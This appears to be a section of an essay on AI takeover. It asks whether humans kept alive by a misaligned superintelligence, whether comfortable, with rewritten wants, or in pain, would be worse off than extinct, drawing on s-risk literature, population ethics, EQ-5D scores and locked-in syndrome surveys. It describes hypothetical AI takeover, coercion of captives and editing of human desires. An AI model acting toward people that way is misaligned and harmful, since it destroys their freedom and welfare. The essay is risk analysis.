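
The best reason to doubt that survivors would suffer is that an efficient AI would eventually have little use for people, and pain tends to make people worse at their jobs. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", meaning that they accept cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, and stop when they find an easier way. For example, cheap meat grown from cells could end factory farming even if nobody became kinder. A superintelligence would be very good at finding such alternatives.

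An AI that could edit minds might not need pain either. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would feel more or less wonderful but never bad. Such a mind would avoid danger because danger would make it slightly less happy.

An indifferent AI would have no reason to look for a painless design if a painful one worked. Human brains already feel pain, so the AI would have to make an effort to remove it. Happy workers are also not necessarily the most productive. Bostrom notes that anxious or unhappy minds might do better under some conditions, in which case competition would favour them. The economist Robin Hanson expects that uploads working almost constantly would still be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness being profitable.

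Livestock are a discouraging precedent for people an AI kept alive only because they were useful. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020, even as farmers gained the wealth and technology to treat their animals better.

People might also cope better with bad conditions than an observer would expect. Sotala and Gloor mention a study in which slum-dwellers in Calcutta were less satisfied with life than wealthier people but still satisfied with many parts of it. They add that life satisfaction isn't the same as freedom from suffering. The slum-dwellers also had families and religious practices, which an AI might not allow its captives to keep.

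Most published estimates of the overall risk are comparisons rather than numbers. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction risks. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are "much less likely" than human extinction, and *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* also rates suffering as less likely than extinction. Part of the disagreement may come from what they count. Sotala and Gloor include suffering among artificial workers, simulated minds and future populations, which could happen without any human survivors, while DiGiovanni compares only the worst cases. DiGiovanni notes that nobody has direct evidence of s-risks and that most agents have little reason to want suffering. He adds, however, that more powerful technology could greatly increase the suffering agents cause while pursuing other goals.

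In one of the few numerical estimates, Kokotajlo informally put the chance that an error would make an AI maximise the opposite of human values at about 1 in 30,000. He thought the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate covers only one way the survivors' lives could be made bad, and it rests on his judgement because nobody can measure how often such errors would persist through the training of a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks outcomes worse than death are possible but gives no separate probability for them.

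None of these estimates covers augmented survivors, whose prospects would depend on why the AI had kept them. If it cared slightly about people and respected their objections, they could live quite well. An AI might be unlikely to keep people for their labour or as hostages, but if it did, they would be much more likely to suffer. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists both exploiting humans as resources and hurting them to force compliance among the ways that misaligned AI could cause suffering. Machine parts would make both easier. If augmentation saved someone's life by making them useful, it would therefore also put them in one of the groups most likely to suffer.

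## Could such survival be worse than extinction?

Whether survival could be worse than extinction depends partly on what "worse" means. It could be worse for the survivors, if they would have been better off dying in the takeover. It could be worse in total, if suffering outweighed happiness across all the lives that followed. It could also be worse for reasons that have little to do with how anyone feels, such as people's loss of freedom.

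Whether survival is worse than death for a particular person is a separate question from whether the outcome is worse than extinction overall. Suppose an AI keeps 1,000 people alive, of whom 900 live happily and 100 are in constant agony. Survival is better than death for the 900 and worse than death for the 100. Whether the outcome is worse than extinction overall depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh agony.

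Much of the harm of extinction would occur even if a few people survived. If an AI killed eight billion people and kept 1,000 augmented ones alive, the outcome would differ from extinction only in what happened to those 1,000 people and anyone born after them.

### Bostrom's categories

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this definition, a humanity that survived only as an AI's captives would already have suffered an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the harm is endurable, like a car theft, or terminal, like death. He also counted a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people as terminal.

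In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes: humanity could go extinct, stagnate forever, develop its technology fully but end up with a hopelessly flawed civilisation, or build a good civilisation and later ruin it. Life under a misaligned AI would probably count as hopelessly flawed, whether people lived in a comfortable zoo or a torture chamber. We therefore can't use the classes to determine which kinds of survival would be worse than extinction.

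Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks includes a severity called "hellish" but gives no examples of it. Sotala and Gloor suggest long torture followed by death for one person, and a "global hellscape" for humanity. They place both one step beyond "terminal" in severity. They also offer a simplified test that scores a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. By that test, 501 mildly unhappy people and 499 ecstatic ones would be worse than nobody at all, which shows why the intensity of people's feelings has to count too.

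### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. Philosophers disagree about whether there being no humans afterwards would make it worse.

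People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. If humanity died out because everyone freely chose to have no children, they would see nothing bad in that. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications. People who hold a further-loss view think extinction would also be bad because it would prevent such things as future generations, art and science. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% of humanity dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, though almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

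Torres applies these views to an AI that kills everyone, but they also apply to one that spares 1,000 people. On an equivalence view, killing those people too would add 1,000 deaths to eight billion. It could even be a mercy if they faced lifelong agony. On a further-loss view, much depends on whether the survivors would preserve what extinction would destroy. They might preserve much of it if they raised children and wrote songs, but almost none if they were wired into a machine. They might also be too few to last. Torres notes that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist could be from 150 to 40,000 people.

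People who agree that human extinction would be terrible may mean different things by it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, an AI that counted as our descendant and had comparable moral status could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Augmented humans count as human whether the word covers only our species or these other descendants too, but under the broader definition humanity might continue without them.

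### Three kinds of survivor

Survivors might be comfortable but have no power over their future, contented only because the AI had rewritten what they wanted, or in lasting pain. The table shows how each case seems to compare with extinction under several ethical views. These comparisons are inferences, since none of the views was designed for augmented captives.

| What matters | Comfortable but powerless | Contented, with rewritten wants | In lasting pain |
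|---|---|---|---|
| Total happiness minus suffering | Better | Better | Worse |
| Suffering above all | Better or about equal | Better or about equal | Much worse |
| People who are already alive | Better for those spared | Depends on whether the rewriting amounts to death | Worse for those kept |
| Humanity continuing | Better, but with great losses | Perhaps slightly better | Depends on what they can preserve |

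If total welfare is what matters, the number of future lives matters a great deal. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a steady population and 100-year lifetimes. On the same assumptions, a settlement of 1,000 people would produce 100 million lives, one five-millionth of Sagan's figure. If those lives were happy, they would still be far better than none. If they were miserable, the AI would do much less harm by letting the settlement die out.

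*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that comfortable but powerless survival is a likely outcome if an AI cares even slightly about people. The survivors would lose nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies that humanity could otherwise reach, and with them the chance to grow into minds as powerful as the AI. Their small share would also limit how long they could last as matter and energy ran short in the distant future. One commenter thought this outcome would be unstable, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share power.

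If humans survived only in a comfortable settlement, humanity would lose almost as much of its best possible future as it would through extinction. But the survivors' lives could still be happy, so anyone who thinks happy lives are good should prefer this outcome to extinction.

People who give priority to suffering may disagree. Sotala and Gloor describe a view on which happiness is only the absence of suffering, so creating happy lives has no value in itself. Setting aside existing people's wish to live, someone with this view could be indifferent between a settlement without suffering and no settlement. On another view, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so one tortured person would make survival worse than extinction even if a million others were happy. This would imply that humanity's survival today is also worse than extinction, because people are being tortured now. Some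 pro-extinctionists would accept that conclusion, but most people would not.

Surveys suggest that ordinary people give suffering more weight than happiness but think enough happiness can outweigh it. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) found that participants on average wanted more than one happy person to make up for each unhappy one. Participants also thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. However, they sometimes preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, so their first reactions may not be a reliable guide.

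For people who care mainly about those already alive, survival of the species isn't enough. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one reply describes an AI that lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. An AI could also look after everyone now alive for the rest of their lives but allow no children. Someone concerned only with existing people could accept this, but someone who wanted humanity to continue could not.

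The hardest case is survivors who are content because the AI rewrote their wants. If only happiness counts, the AI has treated them well. If the rewriting was drastic enough to amount to death, it has killed one person and created another. The survivors might also lose interest in singing, jokes and friendship, and let them disappear. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that extinction would end these things, and that to value something is partly to want it to last. Survival without them would be a poor substitute for human life as we know it, but it wouldn't obviously be worse than extinction.

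### Is a kind master bad enough?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even this would be a disaster. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of their interests as they see them, even if it never uses this power. A dog whose owner lets it run around the house, for example, is free only for as long as the owner allows.

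A kind owner still has an owner's power, so a benevolent AI would still dominate us. Sparrow considers an AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it. He thinks they would be free only if they could stop the AI when it ignored them, as citizens can overthrow a government, and nobody could stop a superintelligence. Nor would it be enough for him if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm us, because it could still do so if it did want to. It would have to be incapable of acting against people's interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit.

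He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", in which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on an AI's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it. Ordinary people could hide their resentment, but augmented humans might not be able to if the AI could read their implants.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests a reply. Physics governs everything people do without coercing them, and a superintelligence that valued non-coercion could similarly run the world while leaving people's decisions their own. But the laws of physics don't change, whereas Sparrow is concerned about a ruler that could change its mind about us. The analogy would work only if the AI had made its restraint irreversible.

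Sparrow rejects the reply that people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, because it ignores how unequal power affects people who are never openly threatened. Many employees, for example, try to anticipate a manager's moods even if the manager hasn't yet punished anyone.

Even if Sparrow is right about freedom, he hasn't shown that survival would be worse than extinction. He is arguing against building a superintelligence, so he compares life as its pet with life before it exists. After a takeover, the alternative might be death, which would leave people no freedom either. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances where we should agree to become an AI's pet. Many people have lived under dictators and still wanted to go on living. Domination is a good reason to think a comfortable life would be less good, but a much weaker reason to think it would be worse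 than no life at all.

### Lives that people judge worse than death

Health research provides some evidence about when people would rather be dead. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being incontinent, needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Many of them were imagining these conditions rather than living with them. In countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, people who choose it have judged their own lives to be worse than death.

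Health economists measure such judgements with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, giving 3,125 possible health states. Members of the public imagine living in some of these states, and researchers use their answers to score every state on a scale where 1 is full health, 0 is being dead, and negative scores are worse than being dead. In the latest UK scores, based on 1,200 adults who valued ten states each, the worst state scored −0.567, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*.

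To value a state worse than death, an interviewer typically asks how short a healthy life someone would accept instead of ten healthy years followed by ten years in that state. Someone who would accept 4.33 healthy years is giving up 5.67 to avoid the bad decade, which gives a score of −0.567. Nobody can give up more than all ten healthy years, so a score can't go below −1. The method therefore can't distinguish a terrible illness that scores −1 from torture many times worse.

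*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new scores to 7,169 adults surveyed in 2017. About 1.2% were in states that scored below zero, compared with 0.7% under the scores published for England in 2018. The survey left out people in care homes and other institutions. According to *Valuing health-related quality of life*, 5.1% of possible states count as worse than death under the 2018 scores, compared with more than a third under the older UK scores. The questionnaires and methods differed, so people's views may not have changed that much.

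These scores don't show that 1.2% of adults wish they were dead, because other people produced them by imagining those adults' health. They also don't show what anyone thinks about extinction. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that participants consider their own health. Someone might prefer their own death to a painful illness and still want humanity to continue.

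### What people with locked-in syndrome report

People who have actually lost nearly all control over their bodies can give better evidence about one part of the problem. Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves a person conscious but paralysed and unable to speak. Many patients communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) asked members of a French patients' association to rate how they felt from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before they became locked in).

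Of 168 people invited, 91 replied and 65 gave complete enough answers to analyse. Bruno and colleagues counted the 47 patients (72%) who scored 0 or above as happy, and their median score was +3. The other 18 were counted as unhappy, with a median of −4. Patients who had been locked in for longer, had recovered some speech or didn't suffer from anxiety were more likely to be happy.

Because of the missing answers, the share of happy people among everyone invited could be anywhere from 28%, if the other 103 were all unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the likely biases made patients seem happier than they were. People who skipped the questions about well-being had more pain, and the patients needed helpers to answer, which may have discouraged complaints. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome* adds that the survey couldn't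 include anyone unable to communicate at all.

Unhappy patients may also have died sooner, making it look as if people became happier with time. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) avoids part of this problem by comparing the same 39 patients' answers in 2007 and 2013. Nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. But this study, too, could only include people who had survived.

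Even the happy patients' answers are hard to interpret. Only about half wanted resuscitation if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy patients. Yet only four of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of the 51 patients reported pain, and most of them hadn't told clinical staff about it.

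The survey is still good evidence that extreme dependence doesn't always make life worse than death. Healthy people are poor judges of this. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that patients report a better quality of life than their relatives and carers assume. A person whom an AI kept alive with machines might also find more to live for than we expect. The link between speech and happiness suggests that some augmentations could help.

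But 64% of the patients lived at home, 64% had a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. An AI's captives might have no family, and their caretaker might not want them to recover. The survey therefore provides little evidence about lives spent under deliberate cruelty or in endless pain.

People can also adapt to bad lives. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discussion includes an argument that friendship and achievement are part of a good life, so someone without them could be badly off even if they had adapted and felt content. A reader objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since it treats a life as bad when the person living it doesn't. The same disagreement arises over contented survivors whose wants an AI has rewritten, although a patient who adapts at least does so without anyone choosing their new desires.

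### The break-even sum

Even if some survivors would have good lives, we may not know in advance whether survival would turn out well. Suppose it brings a good outcome worth *G* with probability *p*, and otherwise a bad outcome that is *B* below zero. If extinction is worth zero, survival is better on average when:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*B* > 0, which means *p* > *B*/(*B* + *G*)

If the bad outcome is nine times as bad as the good one is good, survival is better than extinction only if *p*, the probability of the good outcome, is above 0.9. At *p* = 0.8, with *G* = 1 and *B* = 9, the expected value of survival would be 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so extinction would be better.

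| *B* divided by *G* | *p* must exceed | Possible source of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.567 | 0.36 | The worst EQ-5D state compared with full health |
| 1 | 0.50 | Happiness and suffering equally intense and equally important |
| 9 | 0.90 | An invented example |
| 100 | 0.99 | A small pilot survey |

In a pilot survey for Caviola and colleagues' research, 172 people said how many happy people a new world would need for them to create it if it also had 10 people who generally suffered. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering one. The larger studies found a weaker preference for avoiding suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that ordinary views still support giving priority to preventing futures with many miserable beings. That doesn't establish that extinction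 would be better than survival, because that also depends on how likely such a future is.

*Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* similarly distinguishes how much good a person thinks is needed to outweigh the bad from how much of each they expect. Two people could agree about what an AI would do and still disagree about whether to hope for survival, because they weigh suffering differently. If no amount of good can outweigh torture, survival is better than extinction only if it is certain to involve no torture.

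Setting extinction at zero is also a choice. Someone who holds a further-loss view might put it at −2, because of everything humanity would never do. With *B* = 9 and *G* = 1, survival would then be better than extinction if *p* were above 0.7. The calculation assumes that the survivors would preserve whatever extinction would destroy, even if their own lives were bad.

### Rescue and a way out

Extinction is final, whereas a bad life might improve if another AI freed the captives or their captor changed its plans. Suppose the survivors' lives would last 100 years, and the totals of 9 and 1 build up evenly over that time. If rescue came after 50 years and the remaining years were good, the life would be worth −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 instead of −9. A 20% chance of this would raise the average value of the bad outcome only to −8, and the required *p* would fall from 0.9 to about 0.89.

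An earlier and likelier rescue would lower the required *p* further. With a 50% chance of rescue after one year, it would be about 0.80. But good lives could also turn bad, since Sparrow's kind master might stop being kind. If people with good lives had a 10% chance of falling into misery after 50 years, and nobody ever rescued the others, the required *p* would rise to about 0.95.

The ability to end one's own life would make a much larger difference. If everyone in the bad outcome did so after a year, they would suffer for one year instead of 100. *B* would fall from 9 to 0.09, and survival would be better on average if *p* was above about 0.08. This calculation ignores the grief of those left behind and assumes that people would recognise when their lives were no longer worth living. Someone hoping for rescue might reasonably stay alive.

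Bruno and colleagues recommend that newly locked-in patients who ask to die should wait, because it may take a year to find out how well they will adapt. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post agrees that patients should know about adaptation, but argues that keeping competent people alive against their informed wishes is "hard paternalism". A misaligned AI might keep people alive against their wishes without even believing it was for their own good.

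Tony Nicklinson, a British man with locked-in syndrome, could not end his life without help. *Locked out of life* (Beel and Scorer, 2012) reports that he told a court he was "fed up" and did not want another 20 years like this. His family and doctors couldn't legally help him die, though the law let him refuse treatment. An augmented captive kept alive by machines might not be able to refuse even that.

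Sotala and Gloor observe that leaving someone in enormous suffering with no meaningful way to escape could violate a right to autonomy. For someone who accepts such a right, being unable to leave is a wrong in addition to the suffering. A way out would also have to be open to people born in captivity, who never chose to survive. And it would protect people only if the AI hadn't edited their desires so that nobody wanted to leave.
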